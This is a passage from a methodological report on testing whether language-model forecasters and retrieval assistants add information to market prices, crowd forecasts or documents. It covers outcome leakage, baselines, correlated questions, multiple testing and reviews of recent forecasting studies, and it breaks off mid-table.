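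The usual check for leakage compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data end. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models using only questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Training data are more useful for predicting events soon after the cutoff, so accuracy falls on later questions even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this decline from leakage, however many questions there are.

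A sudden jump at the cutoff is better evidence, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's Brier score (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), using real-time forecasts from related models as the comparison. Only 60 of the 399 questions resolved before the cutoff, so the estimate depends on a small sample. If there is no clear cutoff, an analyst can instead subtract the change in a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes, provided both models' knowledge fades at the same rate.

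Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to use only what they could have known before 2023. This closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between questions from before and after the models' cutoffs. When the models wrote out their reasoning, about 98% of it contained no reference to later events, yet a gap remained. Some of that gap may come from recency or from harder questions, but the absence of later events from a model's reasoning is not enough to rule out leakage.

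### Does accuracy rise with recall?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, proposed a test that needs no second model. For each forecast f, they measure the model's "lookahead propensity" L, a sign of how much it remembers about the outcome, and estimate

outcome = β₁f + β₂L + β₃(f × L) + error

If β₃ is positive, the forecast predicts the outcome better where the model remembers more, which suggests that memory contributed to its accuracy.

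Their first version estimated L as the likelihood that the prompt had appeared in the training data. Such estimates are unreliable. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) applied a standard estimate to Federal Reserve documents, then searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for exact passages from them. Among documents of the same type and year, the score barely separated those in the training text from the rest (0.54, where 0.5 is chance). The score mostly reflected a document's era and type.

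In a June 2026 revision, Gao and colleagues measure recall directly. They give the model a company's name and a date and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. L is the total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of about 99.99% without seeing any news.

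They then had the model classify 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the company's shares. Each step up this scale predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher, and a one-standard-deviation rise in L increased this difference by 0.067 points, or 32%. When the model predicted companies' investment from earnings calls, the same rise in L increased the effect by 12%.

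Neither interaction was significant after the model's December 2023 cutoff. In the later headline sample, however, L was below 0.0001 for every company and date, which leaves almost no variation from which to estimate β₃. The drop in L is good evidence that L measures memory, but the lack of a significant β₃ adds little to that evidence.

*Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026) raises two more problems. Companies with a high L tend to be large or in the news, and the model may forecast their outcomes better for reasons other than recall. The test can also miss a leak when the model recalls some outcomes exactly and forecasts the rest without recall, because the slope of the outcome on the forecast can then be 1 in both groups, which makes β₃ zero.

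To use the test on an intermediary, an analyst can replace f with the intermediary's departure from the source, f − g. The test still can't distinguish recalled outcomes from genuine departures of the right size, because both have a slope of 1. Comparing the log-likelihood gain on questions with high and low L would reveal recall, since perfect recall produces a far larger gain. The recall query also needs its own baseline. When Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US economic growth had exceeded 2% in a given quarter, models that could not have recalled the answer still scored up to 0.64 (where 0.5 is chance), probably because they associated certain periods with strong growth.

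### Leaks through search results and questions

Many backtests rely on search engines' date filters to exclude pages published after a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions and fetched about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. Leaks came from old articles with current headlines in a sidebar, databases that kept their original date after updates, and pages with wrong dates. Some pages also revealed the answer by what they left out. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war showed that there had not been one by 2024.

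A model that read only pages with strong leaks had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.242 with clean pages and 0.244 with no pages. This is close to a worst case, because every question had a page that gave the answer, and an ordinary search would have mixed that page with many others. *ForecastGym* made a more realistic comparison on 60 questions. Forecasts based on search results saved while the questions were open scored 0.224, while those based on date-filtered searches run after the questions had settled scored 0.194, 0.137 and 0.080, depending on the search engine. In the benchmark's main test, models trailed the market by only 0.03 to 0.07, so a leaky search engine could make a model appear to beat the market when it doesn't.

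Checking every page would still miss some leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that search engines rank old pages using information from after the pages were published. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently features the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

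The choice of questions can also give away the answer. For example, a test in 2025 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset published by Halawi and colleagues in 2024 had resolved early in this way. Evaluators can avoid this problem by including a question only if they could have confirmed either answer by the evaluation date.

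### Live forecasts, training cutoffs and dated archives

| Safeguard | Leaks it prevents | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecasts on open questions | All leaks of the outcome | Results can take months, and products tested at different times answer different questions |
| Questions that resolve after the training cutoff | Leaks through training | Search can still leak, and the stated cutoff may be wrong |
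| An archive of documents from before the forecast date | Most leaks through search | The model may remember the outcome, and the archive covers less than the live web |
| A live search with a filter for later information | Obvious leaks through search | The filter misses some leaks and can distort the remaining evidence |

Model developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but the model may still know about later events. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. The model may have guessed the date from earlier reports, but Paleka and colleagues still suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the official cutoff or using the model's release date instead.

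Cutoffs also matter for rankings. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 models on Manifold questions. Frontier models' advantage over small ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Those questions may also have differed in difficulty, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

An archive has to hold what a forecaster would have found at the time. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that some benchmarks collect pages for each question while it is open, so they need a new collection for every new period. It instead builds questions afterwards from a news archive collected independently of them. Even with an archive, a newer model may still remember the outcomes from its training data. *OracleProto* (2026) grades evaluation designs separately on whether they freeze the evidence and on whether resolved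 questions remain valid for newer models.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) keeps the live web and uses a language model to remove content that was published after the forecast date or reveals the outcome. This preserves more of what an agent can normally do, but the filter has access to the question and the correct answer, so what the agent sees can depend on the outcome. Paleka and colleagues note that a filter may also remove a page that was later corrected but might have misled a forecaster at the time, which makes the system look better than it was.

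### An out-of-date source

Suppose a market prices every question at 0.5 in the morning. By the afternoon, news has moved the price to 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the rest, and the new prices are calibrated. A product that copies the afternoon price adds 0.193 nats to the morning price but nothing to the afternoon price. Using the morning price as the baseline is an easy mistake to make if a dataset stores one price a day while the product reads news published minutes ago.

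To check for this error, the analyst can record when the product last retrieved anything and compare its output with the source's first value after that moment. If the source is available only at intervals, the analyst can report results against the values immediately before and after the retrieval. A gain that appears only against the earlier value may come entirely from timing. It may also mean that the product retrieved news before the market price reflected it, but that lead is useful only to someone who can act before the price moves.

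Revised documents cause a similar problem. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues cite evidence that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest that uses those databases gives the product corrections that nobody had in 2001. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this in their tests on US growth and inflation by using economic data as they stood on each forecast date.

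Timing can also make the product look worse than it is. A market's closing price reflects months of news that was not available to a model without search. Douven therefore also scored the market's price at each model's training cutoff, and the models were still much less accurate than the market.

### A source with a known bias

A product can seem to add information by correcting a bias that anyone could correct from past results. The unrestricted regression removes a bias that is the same for every topic, but it can miss one that varies by topic. For example, suppose a market prices every question at 0.5, but the event happens for 60% of economic questions and 40% of legal ones. A product that forecasts 0.6 for economic questions and 0.4 for legal ones adds 0.020 nats to the price, even though its forecasts use nothing about a question except its topic.

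To avoid crediting the product with information when it only corrects the source's calibration errors, the analyst should first recalibrate the source using only questions that resolved before the forecast date. If there are enough questions, the analyst should do this by topic. Using the test questions would build hindsight into the source's forecasts and could hide real information in the product. The analyst should apply the same correction to the combined forecast.

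Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether signals that language models extracted from Federal Reserve documents could improve three professional forecasts. Their baseline was each forecast minus its average past error. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found no significant improvement over that baseline in any of the 48 tests. Subtracting the average error improved GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of US growth, without any text. If they had used the raw GDPNow figure as the baseline, they could have attributed that improvement to a language model.

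### A weak source

Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that it is easier to add information to a thinly traded market than to a busy one, so a vendor that picks the market can influence the result.

Even a statistical model that looks sound can be a weak source. Arunkumar and colleagues built a model to forecast US growth from eleven monthly indicators. Its error was 1.913, slightly worse than the 1.890 they got by using the running average of past growth as the forecast. They reported this themselves and warned that any gain over the model was a gain over a baseline with no skill.

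Comparing a search product with a model that cannot search is another way to use a weak baseline. In *ForecastGym*, giving five models search results improved their Brier scores by 0.035 to 0.082. A vendor could present all of this improvement as its own contribution, although a buyer could get much of it from an ordinary search tool.

The comparison should include the best alternative the buyer could easily use. If the product's coefficient falls to zero when the regression includes a busier market's price, the product may only be relaying that price, even if nobody intended it to.

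### Related questions

Ten questions about the same election don't provide ten independent tests. If questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then N questions are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 856 earnings-call contracts in the previous section came from 70 calls, or about 12 per call. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 400 independent contracts, and with 0.5 about 130. The correlation that matters is in the quantity the test averages, such as c in the encompassing test. Ignoring it makes the standard errors too small, so chance results look significant.

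Paleka and colleagues show how a forecaster could exploit correlated questions, even by accident. Suppose 100 questions all depend on the outcome of one election with even odds. An honest forecaster gives 0.5 every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another guesses the winner, gives 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly, and scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. If several products make such bets, the one ranked first is probably lucky, and a test that treats the 100 questions as independent will mistake that luck for overwhelming evidence of skill.

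The analyst should group questions by the underlying event when calculating standard errors, and repeat the evaluation over separate periods with different forecast dates. Leaving out one period at a time shows how much the result depends on each. In Arunkumar and colleagues' growth forecasts, one model's apparent advantage over models without later knowledge was 3.4% overall, 7.7% without 2020 and −0.9% without 2021.

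Forecasts with overlapping horizons need the correction described earlier, which can produce a negative variance. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating the negative variance as zero, a proposed fix that makes the test statistic infinite. In an encompassing test, any positive average of c would then automatically count as information added by the intermediary.

### The best of many products

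If 20 products add nothing and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 64%. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. In Arunkumar and colleagues' growth forecasts, the best modern model's improvement over the forecast without text had a p-value of 0.047, which rose to 1.00 after Holm's correction for 26 tests.

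The count of attempts should include every prompt, model version and subset of questions that the vendor tried, but outsiders rarely know that number. Testing the winning product on a fresh set of questions removes the need to know it.

Weights must also be scored on questions that weren't used to fit them. Fitting 15 models' weights to 160 questions and scoring them on the same questions would show a gain of about 15/(2 × 160) = 0.047 nats even if no model's answers were informative. Douven avoided this by fitting the weights on 160 earlier questions and scoring them on 94 later ones. The earlier questions may have leaked into some models' training data, which could have distorted the weights but not inflated the scores on the later questions.

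### How many questions a test needs

The test of one added coefficient compares 2N times the log-likelihood gain with 3.84, which is 1.96². To have an 80% chance of passing, the true gain must be large enough for 2N times the gain to reach (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The number of independent questions required is therefore

N ≈ 7.85 / (2 × gain)

The approximation gives about 3,900 questions for a gain of 0.001 nats, 390 for 0.01 and 44 for 0.09, but it is rough when N is as small as 44.

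The analyst needs more questions when the questions are related or when testing several products. If the 390 questions came in groups like the earnings-call contracts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the analyst would need about 830. Testing 20 products at a significance level of 0.05/20 raises the factor in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 14.9, so detecting a gain of 0.01 requires about 750 independent questions.

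### When the test finds nothing

With 100 independent questions, a test has only a 29% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01 nats, so an analyst who takes a nonsignificant result to mean that the product added nothing would usually miss a gain of that size. Zhang and Stadie address this by reporting the smallest effect each test could reliably detect, which is 2.8 standard errors. They tested four leading models and found no significant leakage at the models' own cutoffs, but the tests could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11.

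An equivalence test asks the question the other way round. The analyst chooses the smallest gain that would matter, called the margin, before seeing the results. The hypothesis to reject is that the true gain is at least that large. At the 5% level, the test rejects it if

√(2N × measured gain) < √(2N × margin) − 1.645

With 1,000 questions and a margin of 0.01 nats, the measured gain must be below 0.0040 nats to pass the test for a gain smaller than the margin. In the ordinary test, a measured gain above 0.0019 nats is significant. A measured gain of 0.003 nats passes both tests, so the product probably adds something, but less than the buyer cares about.

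If the product truly adds nothing, a study needs about 8.6/(2 × margin) questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain is below the margin. That is 430 questions for a margin of 0.01 and 4,300 for 0.001, slightly more than it takes to detect gains of those sizes. As with the encompassing tests, the result applies only to the kind of combination used in the regression.

Leakage, an old price or a weak source would normally inflate the measured gain, so they are unlikely to explain a result below the margin. Treating related questions as independent is a more serious concern here, because it makes the test too likely to rule out a useful gain.

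## What language models add to market prices and crowd forecasts

Prediction markets give the most direct evidence on added information, because the price, the model's forecast and the outcome are all on record. The three main studies disagree. In one, combining market prices with the forecasts of a system that searched the news itself was more accurate than using the prices alone. In another, hundreds of model configurations on ForecastBench added almost no information. In the third, four newer models that read saved search results did not improve on the price either.

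### Ten agents and a supervisor

The positive result comes from AIA Forecaster, the Bridgewater system that gained from both search and the price in the experiment described earlier. Alur and colleagues designed it to work in four steps:

1. Ten agents research the question separately. Each one chooses its own news searches, reads the results, decides what to look up next, and returns a probability with its reasoning.
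2. A supervisor agent reads all ten lines of reasoning, picks out the disagreements and searches again to settle them, for example by looking up how often similar events happen.
3. If the supervisor is highly confident in its revised probability, that probability replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands.
4. The system multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3, because language models tend to stay too close to 0.5.

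On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single agent's forecast had a Brier score of 0.118, the average of ten forecasts scored 0.114, and the full system scored 0.108. The fourth step is reversible, so any improvement from it came from better calibration, not added information.

For a harder test, Alur and colleagues took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025 and asked for forecasts at five dates in the life of each, 1,610 in all. They then found the weighted average of the market price and the system's forecast that best fitted the outcomes, using nonnegative weights that summed to one. They did the same for the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets. The combined scores are for questions left out of the fit.

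| Questions | Price | System | Weight on system (95% interval) | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |
| ForecastBench markets | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |

On the liquid markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but combining the two with a third of the weight on the system reduced the error by about 4%. On ForecastBench, the combination did worse than the system alone. However, the version that scored 0.075 in the earlier experiment had the price in its prompt, so the system had probably already used whatever the price could add.

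The paper gives a lower limit of 0.12 for the system's weight of 0.33, and an interval of 0.53 to 0.80 for the price's weight. Because the weights sum to one, an upper limit of 0.80 for the price implies a lower limit of 0.20 for the system, so either 0.12 or 0.80 is probably a misprint. The system's interval may also be too narrow, because the five forecasts on each market share an outcome. If the calculation treated them as independent and they were perfectly correlated, the true interval would be 2.2 times as wide. Its lower limit would then be about 0.04 if 0.20 is correct, and below zero if 0.12 is.

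Like other regressions whose weights must sum to one, this one can't recalibrate the price, so some of the system's weight may come from correcting the market's calibration. On one ForecastBench round, Vaticinus Research improved the price's Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047 by recalibration alone, about twice the gain Alur and colleagues got from adding their system.

### The leakage audit and a live test

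All of these questions had resolved before the system forecast them, so its searches could have turned up the answers. To check, Alur and colleagues had a language model judge whether the search results contained information from after the forecast date. They then read 502 search records themselves. The model had flagged 16 of the 25 leaks in that sample, along with 65 clean records. From this, they estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information.

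Removing every flagged response changed the system's score on ForecastBench from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Assigning a forecast of 0.5 to every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. These checks are good evidence that leaks did not drive the accuracy results on ForecastBench, but weaker evidence about the liquid markets, because they did not cover those markets and the judge missed more than a third of the leaks in the sample. The gain on the liquid markets is also small enough for a few leaks to matter, since a system that copied the market price except on the 4% of questions where it found the answer would show about the same improvement.

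Alur and colleagues also ran the system without access to prices in August 2025, on markets that were still open, so the outcomes could not have leaked. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market price scored 0.111. Without search, the system did worse than answering 0.5 every time, so it depends on fresh news. The developers acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to distinguish 0.100 from 0.111. The combination regression covers only the older, resolved questions.

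### Twenty-five rounds of ForecastBench

ForecastBench regularly asks a standard set of current models about future events and records the market price or crowd forecast at the same time. Vaticinus Research used 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, with 370,972 forecasts from 342 combinations of model and prompt. The sources were Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and INFER. Some prompts included news articles, and some included the source's forecast.

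The average log-likelihood gain was 0.0012 nats after correction for the bias that makes even useless forecasts appear to help. That is about a twentieth of what the intermediary that adjusted every price by 10 points added in the earlier examples. For the first round, scoring the regressions on held-out questions instead gave a gain of −0.001 nats.

The estimated gain fell by 0.004 nats a year (95% interval 0.002 to 0.008) even as models improved. It averaged 0.0014 nats for models released by mid-2024 and −0.0024 for those released in 2026. But the true gain cannot be negative, so the 2026 average must reflect sampling error or the correction itself. Recent rounds have only about 40 to 100 resolved questions, compared with about 250 in the early ones. The results fit a gain near zero throughout better than a real decline.

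More accurate models did not add more either. Across all rounds, the two models with the best Brier scores, Grok-beta and o3, added 0.004 and −0.001 nats. Llama 3.1 405B added the most, 0.013 nats, although the highest of many noisy estimates is probably partly luck.

ForecastBench also ran 46 configurations twice, once with the source's forecast in the prompt and once without. With the source's forecast in the prompt, all 17 base models gave forecasts closer to it, typically by about 8 percentage points, and all became more accurate, typically improving their Brier score by 0.033. The log-likelihood gain was close to zero in both runs, at 0.0008 nats without the source's forecast and 0.0028 with it. Vaticinus Research concludes that the models had almost no information of their own to lose. Tiwari and colleagues' models did lose some of their own information when given the source's forecast.

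### People on the same questions

A gain this close to zero could mean the questions left nothing for anyone to add. To check, Vaticinus Research applied the same measure to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In the July 2024 round, 23 of them answered at least 20 of the market questions. Their average gain was 0.091 nats (interval 0.060 to 0.124), about 75 times the models' average.

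The superforecasters answered only 56 different questions between them. On those questions, they added 0.084 nats and the models added −0.003, but the interval for the difference is wide, from 0.004 to 0.177. Each person's regression uses only about 28 answers, so the bias correction is approximate and can't be checked on held-out questions. The comparison shows that someone could add information to these prices, but it does not support a ratio as precise as 75 to 1.

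Outside teams have also entered systems that use tools or do their own research. These systems averaged 0.0040 nats, significantly more than the standard models (p = 0.04). But the difference depends on one good round, without which their average falls to about zero. Several of them also read the live web, which makes them the most exposed to leaks. Vaticinus Research treats it as a hypothesis that research adds information and scale does not.

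### Newer models and saved search results

*ForecastGym* removes the search leak by saving evidence in advance. From September 14, 2026, its developers sent queries to four search services every two days while 150 Polymarket and Kalshi questions were open. After the questions settled, they gave the saved results to models released before the collection began, leaving out any result that showed the question's own price.

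| Forecaster | Brier score on 144 settled questions |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |
| 80% market, 20% average of the four models | 0.179 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, released after the questions had settled, scored 0.208, which is within the noise of the best three.

The best weight on the models in these blends is about −0.13, with a standard error of roughly 0.19 if the questions are independent and the size of the disagreements is unrelated to the size of the market's errors. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.5 to 0.24, which excludes AIA Forecaster's weight of 0.33 but not a modest positive weight. If the scores cover every collection date instead of only the last one, the best weight is about 0.02, and the interval is wide enough to include 0.33.

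A trading test gave similar evidence. Whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than 5 points, a simulated trader bought a dollar's worth of the side the model favoured and sold it at the next collection date. The trader lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, and the loss was significant for three of the four models. Fees and spreads account for part of the loss, but prices also tended to move further from the models' forecasts.

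The models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market's, but it had only about half the market's resolution, so it was much worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. On sports results, which made up more than half of the sample, the models scored within 0.004 of the market. Nearly all of the gap came from other subjects, such as album sales, review scores and awards.

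Some of the errors were plain misreadings. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. All four models read about the limits, yet three put the probability between 0.43 and 0.60, while the market probability was 0.06. More often, the crucial fact was missing. One album had first-week sales of 61,000. Every search service had returned projections of at most 46,000, while traders had put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%.

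Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the outcomes and reviewed the 111 cases in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. The ratio is rough because a judge given the answer can easily find a fact that seems decisive in hindsight. But it is supported by a separate comparison, in which changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by only 0.027 when given the same search results.

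### Parity with superforecasters is a different claim

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and measures progress mainly by comparing models with superforecasters. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* scored GPT-4.5 at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they probably already had. The institute last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

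Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputes the claim. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported a score of about 0.039 for superforecasters on market questions in spring 2026, against 0.059 for the best AI. After the July announcement, its *Not So Fast* objected that many of the benchmark's market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about public data. The company also asked whether the leading systems forecast independently or aggregate other forecasts.

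The most important test of added information is whether a system beats the market price it was given, because a system can match superforecasters just by passing on good prices. On August 11, 2026, Dominus counted 442 ForecastBench entrants, among those with enough resolved questions, that had scored worse than the price they were given. Only two entrants, an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median, came close to beating the price after allowing for the number of tests.

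Other leaderboards don't settle the question either. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that claims that models had matched superforecasters conflicted with the standings at the time on both ForecastBench and FutureEval, the benchmark run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Prophet Arena, another live benchmark, does use the market price as its baseline, but that comparison measures replacement advantage rather than added information. It also gives less weight to questions that do little to separate good forecasters from bad.

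### When errors overlap

A less accurate forecast can improve a better one only if the two make different mistakes. For unbiased forecasts there is an exact condition. The best weight on the model is positive if the correlation between its errors and the source's is below

√(source's Brier score / model's Brier score)

This can be checked for two of the studies using their published scores. For AIA Forecaster on the liquid markets, the correlation is about 0.81, below the limit of 0.94, so the system gets a positive weight. For the average of *ForecastGym*'s four models, the correlation is about 0.92, above the limit of 0.90, so it doesn't. Both correlations look high, but the difference of about 0.1 between them is enough to affect whether a forecaster is useful or redundant.

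Forecasters' errors tend to be highly correlated because they are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, for events that happen half the time. They share no information, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96.

This complicates the best-known finding on the subject. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Spiro concludes that the three are effectively one oracle with some noise. That may well be true, but a correlation of 0.77 cannot establish it. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on these questions, and the best model, Claude, scored 0.161. Given those scores, Claude would have added to the crowd forecast only if the correlation between its errors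 and the crowd's was below about 0.72.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that GPT-5's errors and people's errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments. The ForecastBench correlation is hard to trust because both did worse than answering 0.5 every time, which would give a mean squared error of 0.25. People's was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451. Telling GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the combination of GPT-5 and human forecasts with the lowest guaranteed error barely improved. On the experiments, its error fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049.

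Differences between models are worth more than their accuracy scores suggest. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions and tried every way of dividing five forecasts among them, with at most three from any one model. They used an identity for squared error:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

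The best combination used two forecasts from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could substitute for the other. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed most from the rest. The researchers chose the combination using the same questions they scored it on and report no uncertainty intervals, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their sizes. They also did not test whether the combination added anything to the Metaculus crowd's forecasts.

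Crowd forecasts may also come to include the models' information if forecasters consult the models. Spiro tested this on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Crowd forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict, but they also moved toward the outcomes. After controlling for the movement toward outcomes, Spiro estimated the remaining shift toward the models' predictions at 0.023, with an interval from −0.027 to 0.073. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it doesn't rule one out.

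Models' forecasts can move closer to the crowd's and become less accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models forecast companies' earnings per share from their regulatory filings. When the prompt told them to start from the analysts' consensus, the share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%, but the forecasts were further from the earnings the companies later reported.

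### Why the studies disagree

For small improvements on a calibrated source, dividing the gain in Brier score by twice the source's Brier score gives roughly the gain in nats, which makes it easier to compare results reported in the two units.

| Study | Source | News available to the models | Approximate gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | Prices on 322 resolved markets | Their own searches | 0.02 |
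| Vaticinus Research | Prices and crowds, 25 live rounds | Articles in some prompts | 0.001 |
| *ForecastGym* | Prices on 144 markets | Results saved while the questions were open | None found |

Model strength is the least likely explanation. The ForecastBench gain did not rise over two years, and GPT-6.1 Sol did not clearly beat older models on *ForecastGym*'s evidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models without search on about 1,500 recent Polymarket questions. No newer or larger version was significantly better, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Better reasoning seems to help little when a model lacks the relevant news. However, none of these studies gave a flagship model from late 2026 its own search tools, so they provide little evidence about the strongest systems now available.

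Differences in liquidity don't explain the pattern well either. Alur and colleagues call their markets liquid, but they required only 5,000 contracts traded over a market's whole life, so some prices may have been easy to improve on. The ForecastBench rounds include Manifold and INFER, where Tiwari and colleagues' older models added much more than they did on Polymarket, so Vaticinus Research should have found a larger gain if thin markets were the whole explanation. Calibration could account for part of the difference, since Vaticinus Research's regressions recalibrate the price and Alur and colleagues' regression does not.

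Search is a better candidate explanation. AIA Forecaster's agents followed up on what they read, while *ForecastGym*'s models received the results of queries that another model had planned, and those results often lacked the decisive fact. But leakage would produce the same pattern. Alur and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues both questioned their models after the outcomes were known, and both found gains. There was no clear gain in the ForecastBench rounds, where the forecasts preceded the outcomes, or in *ForecastGym*, where the evidence preceded them. The audit makes leakage a less likely explanation for AIA Forecaster's result, but doesn't rule it out for the liquid markets.

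A live test could separate the two explanations without being very large. If AIA Forecaster's gain is real, a test would need about 180 independent markets to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The August 2025 trial had 64. *ForecastGym*'s questions were harder to predict, so detecting a gain of the same size there would take about 270 questions instead of 144.

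## Testing retrieval-augmented assistants against the documents they read

To test a retrieval-augmented assistant, an analyst must first decide which answers its documents support. Changing that decision can reduce the measured gain from large to small.

### Three ways to get an answer from documents

Suppose an assistant searches a company's files to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about its suppliers. Half of the correct answers are "yes", and the assistant gets 90% right. Anyone who can't find an answer in the files guesses, and is right half the time.

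The simplest reference is the best retrieved passage, quoted verbatim. If it settles 400 of the questions, a user who relies on it gets those right along with half of the other 600, for an accuracy of 70%. The passage contains nothing from a language model, but it can't settle a question that needs two documents, such as a contract with the deadline and a receipt with the delivery date. It can also score too well on open-ended questions. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule that counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. By that rule, a quoted page with five dates counts as correct if any of them is the right answer.

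A fixed reader reduces both problems. This is a simple system, such as a small language model, that the analyst freezes and instructs to answer only from the retrieved passages. If it settles 600 questions, its accuracy is 80%. The reader also needs a rule for passages that disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. If the fixed reader always follows the first passage, an assistant that merely follows the most recent one will seem to have information that the documents lack.

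The third option is a person who reads the same documents. If a careful person can settle 700 questions, their accuracy is 85%. The assistant's advantage is therefore 20 points over the passage, 10 over the fixed reader and 5 over the person. The right reference for a buyer is still what they would otherwise use. But only the comparison with a careful person comes close to showing whether the assistant has information from outside the files. People have outside knowledge too, so the person should mark the passage that supports each answer.

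In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models against expert reviewers. They took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteers summarise the evidence on medical treatments, and gave the models the studies behind each review. The best model matched the reviewers' conclusion on 62% of the questions. The models tended to do worse on longer texts, and they lacked the experts' scepticism about weak studies. However, the benchmark defines the reviewers' conclusion as the correct answer, so it can't measure whether a model added anything to their reading. Measuring that would require an independent outcome, such as the result of a later and larger trial.

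### Four cells

An analyst can separate the documents' contribution from the model's by measuring accuracy on the same questions in four conditions, or cells. The table shows these cells for the assistant above and for a second one.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
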